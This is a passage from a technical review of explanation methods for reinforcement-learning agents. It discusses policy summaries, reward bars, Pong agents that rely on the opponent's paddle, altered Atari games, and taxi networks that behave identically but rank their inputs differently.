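They tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the version of HIGHLIGHTS with more varied clips helped further when the agents were closest in ability. However,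 people weren't consistently more confident when they were more accurate.

Participants in these experiments judged which agent was better, not what goal it was pursuing. Luss and colleagues left HIGHLIGHTS out of their own user study because it needs Q-values and because important states aren't necessarily states the agent aims for. In an appendix, they used its formula to select single boards from Minipacman. For EAT, it selected boards with Pac-Man next to the pill, and for HUNT, boards with Pac-Man fairly close to the ghost.

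Luss and colleagues are right that these aren't good intermediate goals. But the EAT boards show that being next to the pill is important, which SSX misses. It is important because eating the pill reduces the agent's reward. Luss and colleagues say that SSX shows EAT "ignoring the pill", although training gave the agent a reason to avoid it. The comparison also had no participants. It used single boards from two scenarios per agent, while HIGHLIGHTS normally shows the moves before and after each important moment.

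Amir and Amir acknowledge other problems with the score. It depends on the worst action, even if the agent would never consider it, and a badly trained agent may misjudge which moments matter. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a standard for comparison. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), for example, compares it with a tool that lets people search for particular behavior when looking for an agent's faults.

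### A harder test of what agents want

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man and four to drive on a highway, then asked people to work out the agents' priorities. For pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent preferred, if either. After screening, 159 participants remained for Ms. Pac-Man and 127 for the highway.

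Some participants saw important moments selected with HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw randomly sampled moments. For Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues changed the importance score to the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions that the agents rarely use. A state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50 has an importance of 60 under the original formula and 0.1 under the new one.

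Half of the groups also saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. To produce them, Septon and colleagues trained each agent with a separate Q-value for every kind of reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent chooses its action by the total, so the bars show quantities it uses. In the maze, the bars could distinguish F from G. In F, moving right has a food value of 1, while in G, moving left has a ghost value of −10. But this works only if the display includes the move the agent rejects, because in G, moving right has a value of 0 for both food and ghosts. Septon and colleagues showed bars for every action on the highway but only for the chosen action in Ms. Pac-Man.

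The bars significantly improved people's accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not significantly on the highway, so a result from one game may not apply to another. The hardest questions were those where an agent had only a slight preference. The table shows how often people were right about a driver that preferred speeding up to changing lanes, and about a Pac-Man that preferred eating ghosts to eating normal pills:

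| What participants saw | Driver | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

Only the groups that saw reward bars for the driver did better than guessing among the three answers, which would be right a third of the time. A study with two clearly different agents, such as EAT and HUNT, can't show whether people would recognize slight preferences like these.

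The bars also had an advantage in this task because they displayed the Pac-Man agents' Q-values, which Septon and colleagues used in part to determine the agents' true preferences. They couldn't use the rewards alone, because the agent with equal weights for all rewards focused on normal pills. Each normal pill was worth the least, but there were far more of them than ghosts or power pills.

Participants who saw the bars were more accurate than those who saw only videos, but they weren't more satisfied or more confident. The high ratings for SSX therefore show that people liked its explanations, but add little evidence that people understood the agents.

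## A Pong player that follows the opponent's paddle

User studies measure what people conclude from an explanation. To test whether the explanation is right, researchers can change the game and see whether the agent reacts as the explanation predicts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this with Atari Pong in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents played well and seemed to follow the ball, but they could hardly play once the opponent's paddle was invisible.

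In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. When a player misses the ball, the other scores a point, and the first to reach 21 wins. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Its paddle is therefore almost always level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

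An agent can hit the ball using only this clue. Heights in Pong range from 34 to 190 pixels. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, its height has a standard deviation of about 45 pixels, and the typical error in estimating it from the opponent's paddle is

$$45\sqrt{1-0.996^2}\approx 4\text{ pixels}$$

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an error of 4 pixels rarely matters. The correlation would probably be lower if the opponent faced a good player, whose steep shots it cannot keep up with. But when the ball is moving toward the agent, the opponent has usually just hit it, and its paddle is still close to the ball's height.

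### Two rules, almost the same moves

Suppose one agent moves toward the height of the ball and another moves toward the height of the opponent's paddle. The table shows what they would do in three situations, with heights measured from the bottom of the screen:

| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Agent's paddle | Ball-follower | Paddle-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 120 | 117 | 80 | up | up |
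| Ordinary play, agent almost level with the ball | 120 | 117 | 118 | up | down |
| Opponent has stopped moving | 120 | 60 | 80 | up | down |

The two agents disagree only when the agent's paddle is between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play these heights differ by a few pixels, so either move leaves the agent's paddle close enough to hit the ball.

An explanation that groups frames by action would therefore put nearly the same frames under "up" for both agents. A copy of one agent would also have high fidelity to the other. Comparing future actions as well wouldn't distinguish the agents, because they would keep making almost the same moves. They act differently in the third situation, but it doesn't occur in ordinary play.

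### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues compared two kinds of agents, both trained with PPO on 20 million frames of ordinary Pong. One was a standard neural network that plays from images. The other was their own design, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents). A concept bottleneck forces a model to turn its input into concepts that people understand and to base its output only on those. A SCoBot works as follows:

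1. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as their current and previous positions. In these experiments, it read them from the game's memory.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these properties and relations.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree, and the tree plays the game.

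The game had sticky actions, which repeat some moves at random, so unlike the Pong agents that Danesh and colleagues studied, these agents couldn't rely on a fixed sequence of moves.

After training, the researchers made the opponent invisible. It still played as before:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based agent | 16.4 | about the level of random play |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | about the level of random play |
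| SCoBot without the opponent in its inputs | 17.5 | still plays well |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

An agent at the level of random play misses almost every ball, so the agents must have needed the opponent's paddle to position their own. If they had used it only to aim where the opponent can't reach, as a good player might, hiding it could reasonably have lost them some points, but they should still have been able to return the ball.

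The third agent was bound to cope with a hidden opponent because it never received the opponent's position. Its score of 17.5 in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can play just as well without this information. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for staying level with the ball. These agents could still see the opponent but didn't rely on it either.

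Hiding a visual clue from an agent can lead to a better strategy. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent for Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up to them. An earlier agent tracked the gopher as it moved underground. With the tunnel masked, the new agent waited near the center, moved only when the gopher was digging its way out, and scored higher than the earlier one.

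### Why a decision tree revealed the problem

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the dependence on the opponent by reading a SCoBot's decision tree. In one state, the path tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This led them to examine how the opponent moves, and then to test the agents without the opponent. A method that groups states by action therefore helped them find the right reason, which is good evidence that such methods can be useful.

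The tree could do this because its inputs included the opponent's paddle, unlike those of Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree. The opponent's small delay in following the ball also helped. Suppose that in 3% of the recorded frames, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle require different moves. If the agent follows the opponent, questions about the opponent's paddle can predict every move, while questions about the ball get 3% wrong, so the tree-building algorithm chooses questions about the paddle. If the opponent had tracked the ball perfectly, both kinds of question would have predicted the moves equally well, as with the ghost and its shadow, and the tree could just as easily have tested the ball.

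The tree could also test the opponent's paddle even if the network follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the paddle because it is more reliable than the ball, which flickers on the screen. But a neural network could cope with the flicker by combining the ball's current and previous positions, whereas each split in a tree tests a single number. If the ball's recorded position is unreliable, the opponent's paddle might predict a ball-following network's moves better than the ball does, and VIPER would then produce a tree that tests the paddle.

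A SCoBot's tree controls its actions, so the tree shows what that agent responds to. The image-based agent is a different network, trained separately, so the tree can't show what it responds to. The evidence about the image-based agent comes from hiding the opponent.

### Is a missing paddle just unfamiliar?

The image-based agent was never trained on Pong screens without an opponent. It might have followed the ball in training and failed only because the new screen disrupted its network. SCoBots could have a similar problem, since their formulas still need a value for the missing paddle's vertical position.

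A collapse in score after a visual change doesn't prove that an agent was using the wrong object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) reports that a PPO agent's score in Breakout fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were changed to red. Breakout has no opponent to follow, and the agent may well have been using the ball but recognizing it only in its usual color.

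The second modified version of Pong avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible. As *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains, when the ball starts moving toward the agent, the program holds the opponent where it hit the ball by repeatedly resetting its position in the game's memory until the agent returns the ball. All the objects look normal, but for part of each rally the opponent's vertical position no longer shows where the ball is.

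Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agents on this version without further training. M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are related to DQN, while IMPALA, like PPO, learns action probabilities:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A score of −15 means losing about 21 to 6. The first five agents went from winning to missing the ball 21 times per game.

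The modified game isn't harder to play than ordinary Pong. In *HackAtari*, a PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when it played the modified game, but an agent trained on the modified game scored 18.1 in it. The few people tested scored about the same in both versions, −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 in the modified game. In the larger study by Blüml and colleagues, with at least eight participants per game, people did better when the opponent stopped.

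The test doesn't remove the objection completely, because the agents had rarely seen the ball and the opponent at such different heights. Any test would have this problem, since separating two inputs that always go together requires combinations that training didn't include. But these combinations don't necessarily disrupt a network that plays from images, since IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the margins of error overlap.

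IMPALA would have looked like one of the worst agents in a comparison of ordinary scores. It is unclear why it did better here. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method and its different network helped. According to their main text, PPO used a standard network, but according to their appendix, it used one like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't explain the difference between those two agents.

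### Following the opponent, or partly following it

*HackAtari* describes Pong agents as following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The test scores don't establish that they ignore the ball. Suppose an agent aims for a weighted average of the two heights:

$$\text{target}=w\cdot\text{ball}+(1-w)\cdot\text{opponent}$$

In ordinary play, the target is almost the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1. If the opponent stops 60 pixels from where the ball arrives, the agent's error is $60(1-w)$ pixels. With $w=0.8$, the ball counts four times as much as the opponent, but the agent is still 12 pixels off and misses, because its paddle extends only 8 pixels from its center. A large drop in score therefore shows that the agent depends on the opponent to some extent, but not that it ignores the ball.

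A more direct test would edit single frames. One could take an ordinary frame in which the agent moves up, lower only the opponent's paddle, and check whether the agent now moves down, then restore the paddle and lower only the ball. Repeating this with different distances would give an estimate of $w$ for each agent, without counting points lost because of earlier mistakes.

Agents can also depend on the opponent's weaknesses. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) found that a standard DQN agent perfects a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent can't return, and that changing how the opponent plays during training leads to more general skills. Such an agent might do badly against a different opponent even if it watches the ball. But this can't explain the collapse when the opponent was hidden, because hiding the opponent doesn't change its weaknesses.

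Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is. In a custom version of Pong, agents often scored 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball, but never more than 15 against one that tracked the ball only when it was coming toward the opponent. The 2024 experiment then tested the suggestion on trained agents.

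### What the saliency maps got right

Before the opponent was hidden, Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps for the image-based agents. The maps marked the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle as important. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent watches the ball to hit it and the opponent to aim past it.

The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, and they may have been accurate about the ball too. An agent with $w=0.8$ would depend on all three objects. The mistake is in what the viewer assumes about how the agent uses them. A label such as "up" can mislead in the same way, because the viewer still has to guess what the agent is moving toward.

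By contrast, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps and found that, as the ball approached, its Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. The paper concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. This was a good warning, but it was based on interpreting the maps and wasn't tested by changing the game.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. They added up the saliency of each object over 50 frames and then tested what they inferred from the totals. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN or a related method, QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in agents trained with PPO or another method, A2C. Changing the bricks' color severely reduced the scores of the DQN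 and QR-DQN agents and hardly affected the others. Changing the score display and a wall, both of which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any agent.

This is good evidence that saliency can predict which changes will harm an agent, but the prediction may not hold for other agents trained with the same method. When Blüml and colleagues made all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, up from 123.

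Beylier and colleagues also trained agents on a version of Pong with two balls, then gave them 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more attention, even when the balls swapped colors. Some agents went for a ball that had never earned them a reward, and the saliency totals had shown that they were paying attention to it.

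### Learning how the game works

An agent might avoid the shortcut if it knew that the ball causes the opponent to move, and not the other way round. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, present COMET, a program that tries to learn such rules. A causal world model describes which parts of a game determine which others. COMET builds one in three steps:

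1. It detects the objects on the screen and finds formulas that link their properties to numbers in the game's memory.
2. It searches for formulas that describe how those numbers change at each step.
3. It asks a language model to name the variables.

COMET correctly found the numbers that store the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, using about 8,000 steps from one game of Pong played by a person. But it also wrongly equated the opponent's speed with the ball's vertical speed. The two match in the vast majority of steps, and "same speed as the ball" is a simpler formula than "move toward the ball's height". COMET is meant to prevent agents from learning the Pong shortcut, but its error came from almost the same correlation.

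Dillies and colleagues propose correcting such mistakes by intervening on the game, for example by changing the ball's speed. Placing the ball below the opponent while the ball is moving up would also work, because an opponent that copies the ball's speed would go up, but one that follows its position would go down. Dillies and colleagues intervened by hand to check other parts of the model and planned to build interventions into COMET.

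Even a perfect causal model of Pong would describe the game rather than the agent, which could still depend on the opponent's paddle. A high score doesn't show that an agent has an accurate model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents trained using learned models of Pong and found that the agents were much stronger than their models.

### Altered games beyond Pong

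Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 changes to 17 Atari games. They chose changes that most people would find easy. An agent that fails in a harder game may fail because of the difficulty, but this explanation is less plausible in an easier game. Human participants improved in 13 of 15 modified games, while most agents got much worse. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15, so its good result in Pong was not typical.

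Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can modify them with a few lines of code. The Pong opponent that stops moving is one of the built-in options. They measure the effect of a change by comparing how far the agent is above random play in each version:

$$PC=\frac{(S_{mod}-R_{mod})-(S_{org}-R_{org})}{|S_{org}-R_{org}|}$$

$S$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each measured in both the modified and original games. *HackAtari* reports a score of −20.1 for random play in the modified version of Pong. With a random-play score of −20.7 in ordinary Pong, the PPO agent's $PC$ is about −0.8, so the agent lost about four fifths of its advantage over random play. In tests on 15 of the rebuilt games, PPO agents did worse under most of the changes.

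An agent can fail in an easier version of a game without having used the wrong clue, so Blüml and colleagues go too far when they interpret such drops as proof that agents consistently learn shortcuts. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8 when all the cars stopped. An agent that waits for the car in front of it to pass is responding to the right object, but it would wait forever if that car never moved.

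In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. Without monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agent in Blüml and colleagues fell from 13,525 points to 0. It may have failed because it lost its main source of points, not because it had relied on a misleading clue. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents trained on this version from the start also scored 0. But training on the modified version of Pong produced a strong player, so the failure in Pong is much better evidence of a shortcut. *JAXtari* warns that not every modification is a meaningful test, since some change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy.

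## Taxi-driving networks that behave identically and rank their inputs differently

In Pong, agents that depended on the opponent's paddle seemed to play well until researchers changed the game. An experiment with a simulated taxi gives a more exact example of networks behaving alike for different reasons, because a computer first confirmed that their behavior was identical.

The experiment comes from Gross, Betten and Spieker's *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. The effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashōmon*, which shows a crime from four conflicting perspectives. According to *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023), the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 for models that do a task about equally well but rely on different inputs. Most research on the effect concerns classifiers with similar accuracy. *Translating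 the Rashomon Effect* applies the idea to policies and requires more than similar performance, since the policies must behave identically in every state they can reach.

### Comparing a hundred taxi drivers

The taxi must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. The first job is always the same, but later passengers and destinations are random. Each state has ten numbers: two coordinates each for the taxi, the passenger and the destination, plus the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, how many jobs the taxi has completed, and a marker called "done". The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off.

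Gross, Betten and Spieker calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state of the game. They then trained 100 neural networks to imitate these actions. All the networks had the same training data but started from different random numbers.

To compare the networks, they used a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *COOL-MC*. It combines reinforcement learning with model checking, which calculates exact probabilities from a complete description of a system. The comparison works as follows:

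1. A person describes the game completely, including the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
2. The tool runs the network on the starting state to get its action.
3. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with its probability. It ignores the actions the network didn't choose.
4. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more that matter for the task.
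5. It calculates the probability of completing five jobs from the resulting network of states, called a Markov chain. Two policies behave identically if their chains are the same.

Test games would be less reliable, because passengers appear at random. A network that fails in one game in 1,000 would still have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test games without a failure. The chain includes every possible game, but it can leave out most of the state space. In a two-job version of the taxi game, Gross and colleagues found that one trained policy could reach only 252 of the 8,576 states.

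The 100 networks fell into 10 groups. The largest contained 82 networks that always completed five jobs. The other 18 networks sometimes or always failed, even though they had learned from the same data.

Gross, Betten and Spieker then ranked the ten inputs for each of the 82 networks. They used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input would change the network's output. The rankings differed between networks, although the networks drove in exactly the same way.

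### Why one explanation has to fit all 82

Let $D(\pi)$ be a complete record of a policy's behavior, meaning the states it can reach, the action it takes in each and the transitions between them. If an explanation method uses nothing else, its explanation is a function $E$ of this record. For any two of the 82 networks,

$$D(\pi_i)=D(\pi_j)\ \Rightarrow\ E(D(\pi_i))=E(D(\pi_j))$$

The method must therefore give the same explanation for all 82 networks, even if they differ internally. If one network relies on the fuel level and another on the taxi's position, an explanation that mentions only fuel is wrong about the second. The explanation can still be correct about what the networks share, such as the route they take to a passenger.

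The argument requires the networks' actions and transitions to match. Gross, Betten and Spieker define identical behavior as choosing the same action in every state, but the published algorithm stores only the transitions, so comparing the resulting chains wouldn't guarantee identical behavior. For example, if driving into either wall of a corner had the same effect, two networks that chose different walls would have the same chain.

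The argument applies to a decision tree fitted only to a network's own games, to prototypes learned from recorded states and actions, and to policy graphs built from recorded moves. It doesn't fully apply to VIPER, which also queries the network in states that only the tree reaches. The 82 networks could choose different actions in those states.

Methods that use action probabilities also use information that the chain doesn't contain, because two networks can make the same move but assign it different probabilities. Even exact Q-values can differ between the networks, because the value of a move the taxi doesn't make depends on what the network would do afterward, possibly in states outside the chain.

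### Asking for more jobs

Gross, Betten and Spieker chose five of the 82 networks and calculated how likely each was to complete a longer shift:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

No method that uses only the record of five-job behavior could have predicted these differences, because it would have to predict the same success rate for every network. With seven jobs, network 1 always fails and network 2 always succeeds, so any such prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

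A likely cause is the input that counts completed jobs. In a five-job game, a taxi that is still driving has completed at most four jobs. A taxi on its seventh job has completed six, a number that may never have appeared in training. The networks can respond to it very differently even if they behaved identically before.

The networks' success rates in longer games are the strongest result in the paper, and measuring them doesn't require the rankings or any gradients. The success rates don't show that the rankings are correct, because the paper doesn't test whether a network's ranking predicts its performance. If the paper numbers the networks consistently, the rankings of networks 4 and 5 differ only in the order of the taxi's two coordinates, yet network 4 completes seven jobs 17.6% of the time and network 5 does so 94% of the time.

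The networks also make their mistakes in different states. When the five voted on each action, the taxi always completed seven jobs, which only network 2 could do alone. But the vote never completed eight jobs, and network 2 could. Gross, Betten and Spieker also let a model checker choose any of the actions that the five networks proposed in each state, and it found a policy that always completed ten jobs. The proposals therefore included the moves needed for a perfect policy, but the model checker needed a complete description of the game to pick them out.

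The experiment covers one small game and one way of training. Training networks to imitate an expert doesn't reward them for preparing for tasks beyond the expert's. Agents that learn by trial and error each collect their own experience, so they might behave less alike to begin with. The argument about identical records would still apply to any that did behave identically, but the experiment doesn't show how common such agents are.

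### How different are the rankings?

The paper lists 21 of the 82 networks, and these 21 have nine different rankings among them. In all nine, the five most important inputs are "done", then the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates in varying order, and then whether a passenger is on board. The ten inputs form 45 pairs, and even the two most different of these rankings order only seven pairs differently.

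The list includes only networks that share a ranking with at least one other network. This suggests that the remaining 61 each had a unique ranking, and these rankings may differ more than the listed ones.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) found much greater disagreement among models of real driving scenes. The models had to predict a car's action, such as steering left slowly, and identify the object that caused it. The study compared 100 models made of many small decision trees, which performed within 2% of each other, and 32 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them. The graph networks all performed within 5% of the best one.

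The study measured how much each model's features contributed to its output and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's $W$:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ models rank $n$ features. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank across all models and the average of these totals. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are the same and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

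| Models | Kendall's $W$, all predictions | Kendall's $W$, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Applying the same formula to the 21 taxi networks gives about 0.95. The figure for all 82 is probably lower because of how the paper selected the 21, but the listed rankings are clearly far more alike than those in the driving study. The driving models also had more than 40 features to rank, and the order of unimportant features can vary a lot without mattering much. The top-ranked features were considerably more consistent across the tree-based models.

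The taxi networks behaved identically, but the driving models only performed about equally well overall, so disagreement between the driving models could come partly from differences in what they predict. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller et al. also found that the measured disagreement between classifiers depends on model tuning and the choice of agreement measure.

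Some of the disagreement may arise because there can be more than one good reason for the same action. Spieker and colleagues give the example of a car that could stop because a person is crossing or because a ball is rolling into the street. They suggest asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why a particular model made it. That is a sensible way to study driving, but someone investigating an accident needs to know what the model in that car responded to.

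Poiret and colleagues compared models on five datasets and found that the models' explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and agreed more as the number grew. But the taxi networks already had the expert's action for every state of the game, so more examples from the same game would add nothing new.

### Does a different ranking mean a different reason?

The taxi rankings give a reason for doubt. Judging by its name, the input "done" indicates whether the game is over. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a move to make, so it can't explain why the taxi drives north in one state and picks up a passenger in another, even if a network's output is very sensitive to it.

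The scale of an input also affects its gradient. Suppose a network calculates a score of 3 × done + fuel, where "done" is 0 or 1 and fuel runs from 0 to 10. The gradient is 3 for "done" and 1 for fuel, so ranking the inputs by gradient puts "done" first. But "done" can change the score by at most 3, while fuel can change it by up to 10.

The rankings were also computed from states that were not used to compare behavior. Gross, Betten and Spieker combined the gradients from every state in the training data, including states the taxi never reaches. The 82 networks may act differently in those states, so some of the differences in the rankings could come from different behavior there rather than from different reasons for the same behavior. Using only the reachable states would avoid this.

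Even in a state where two networks act alike, their gradients can differ in ways that have no effect on the choice. Networks often calculate a score $z_a$ for each action and then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_a+100f}}{\sum_b e^{z_b+100f}}=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If $f$ is the fuel level, this change adds 100 to the gradient of every score with respect to fuel. Fuel could then rank first even if it never affects an action. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this property to show that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. Taking the gradients of the probabilities instead of the scores avoids the problem.

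Black, Leino and Fredrikson (*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, 2021) proved a related result for classifiers that answer yes when a score is positive and no when it is negative. They take an unrelated bounded function, add a constant wherever the classifier answers yes, and subtract it wherever the classifier answers no. The new function gives the same answers as the classifier, but it has the unrelated function's gradients except near the boundary between yes and no.

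This proves that such pairs of classifiers can exist, not that training usually produces them. But Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On a credit-risk dataset, models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

Two of the taxi researchers and a colleague later tested whether different rankings correspond to different behavior, using models that predict house prices and wine quality (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*). When explanations named different top features for two models, each model's prediction should have been especially sensitive to the feature named for it. This did not hold in 66% to 76% of such cases, about the same rate as with random importance scores. The researchers conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method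 rather than the models.

Those tests used two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, rather than the gradients from the taxi study, and the top features differed in at most 12% of comparisons. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that networks with different rankings act for different reasons. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compare feature scores for models that make the same prediction, but they also say that the scores don't support causal claims about how the models work inside.

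### What access to the network adds

Anyone who has the network can run it on any input. In the two-job taxi game, they could record a network's action in all 8,576 states instead of only the 252 it reaches. They could also change only the number of completed jobs and check whether the action changes. Neither test requires gradients or knowledge of the network's internal calculations. Gradients and internal calculations become more useful when there are too many inputs to try, because they can suggest which changes to test.

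Access also lets researchers remove an input from the network. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, did this with a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated environment, built from the records of about 17,000 patients, had 716 patient conditions, each described by 47 measurements, and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

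The policy gave patients a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve in this environment. Gross then removed one input at a time by setting its connections to the network to zero, rebuilt the Markov chain and recalculated the survival probability. The probability fell by far the most when the removed input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. In a second test, which shuffled the values of each input between states, this input was the most important in 93.4% of states.

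Gross concludes that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition. Its perfect score in the simulation did not reveal this, and a doctor reading a list of its treatments could easily assume it was responding to failing organs.

The tests show that the network depends heavily on the last dose, but they don't show that it ignores the patient's condition. Sicker patients may have received more fluid, so the last dose could indicate how sick they are. Changing the organ measurements while keeping the last dose the same would show whether the policy also responds to those measurements.

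### Explaining a measured pattern of actions

*BXRL* proposes another use of access to the network, in which a person defines a behavior as a number and then tries to explain why that number is high or low. Its example is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests, where the frequency needs an explanation rather than any single choice of the song.

Formally, a behavior measure is any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy. For a car that follows others too closely, the paper suggests

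$$m(\pi)=\mathbb E_{o\sim\mathcal D_{close}}\big[1-\pi(\text{slower}\mid o)\big]$$

where $\mathcal D_{close}$ is a fixed set of situations with another car close ahead. The measure is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down.

Because the situations are fixed, a computer can differentiate $m$ with respect to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the behavior. A network has far too many parameters for a person to read these results directly, so *BXRL* describes how three existing methods could use a behavior measure:

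- The first compares the gradient of $m$ with the change that each training example made to the network. This estimates which examples strengthened or weakened the behavior in one round of training.
- The second hides different combinations of inputs from the policy and calculates how much each input contributes to $m$. Unlike the other two, it doesn't need the gradient.
- The third searches for the smallest change to the policy that would bring $m$ to a chosen level.

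The paper demonstrates only the measuring step, on a simulated highway, and doesn't implement any of these adaptations. The researchers picked six situations in which an agent changed lanes or sped up and crashed two steps later, and tracked the probability of those actions during training.

A behavior measure can also compare two situations:

$$m(\pi)=\pi(a\mid o_P)-\pi(a\mid o_Q)$$

This comparison can test a reason directly. For the network that moves right when it sees a ghost's shadow on the left, let $o_P$ show both the ghost and its shadow, and let $o_Q$ be the same image without the ghost. Then $m$ is 0 for moving right, because the network moves right in both images. If $o_Q$ is missing the shadow instead, $m$ is 1. An agent that responds only to the ghost would give the opposite results, so this choice of images distinguishes the two agents without differentiation.

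*BXRL* warns that a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never visits. A network may respond arbitrarily to an altered version of Pong, or to an image of a shadow without a ghost, just because the input is unfamiliar. This objection applies less to the longer taxi shifts, because a working taxi could well have to do a seventh job. A failure on that job would affect the passenger whether the cause was a bad rule or an unfamiliar number.
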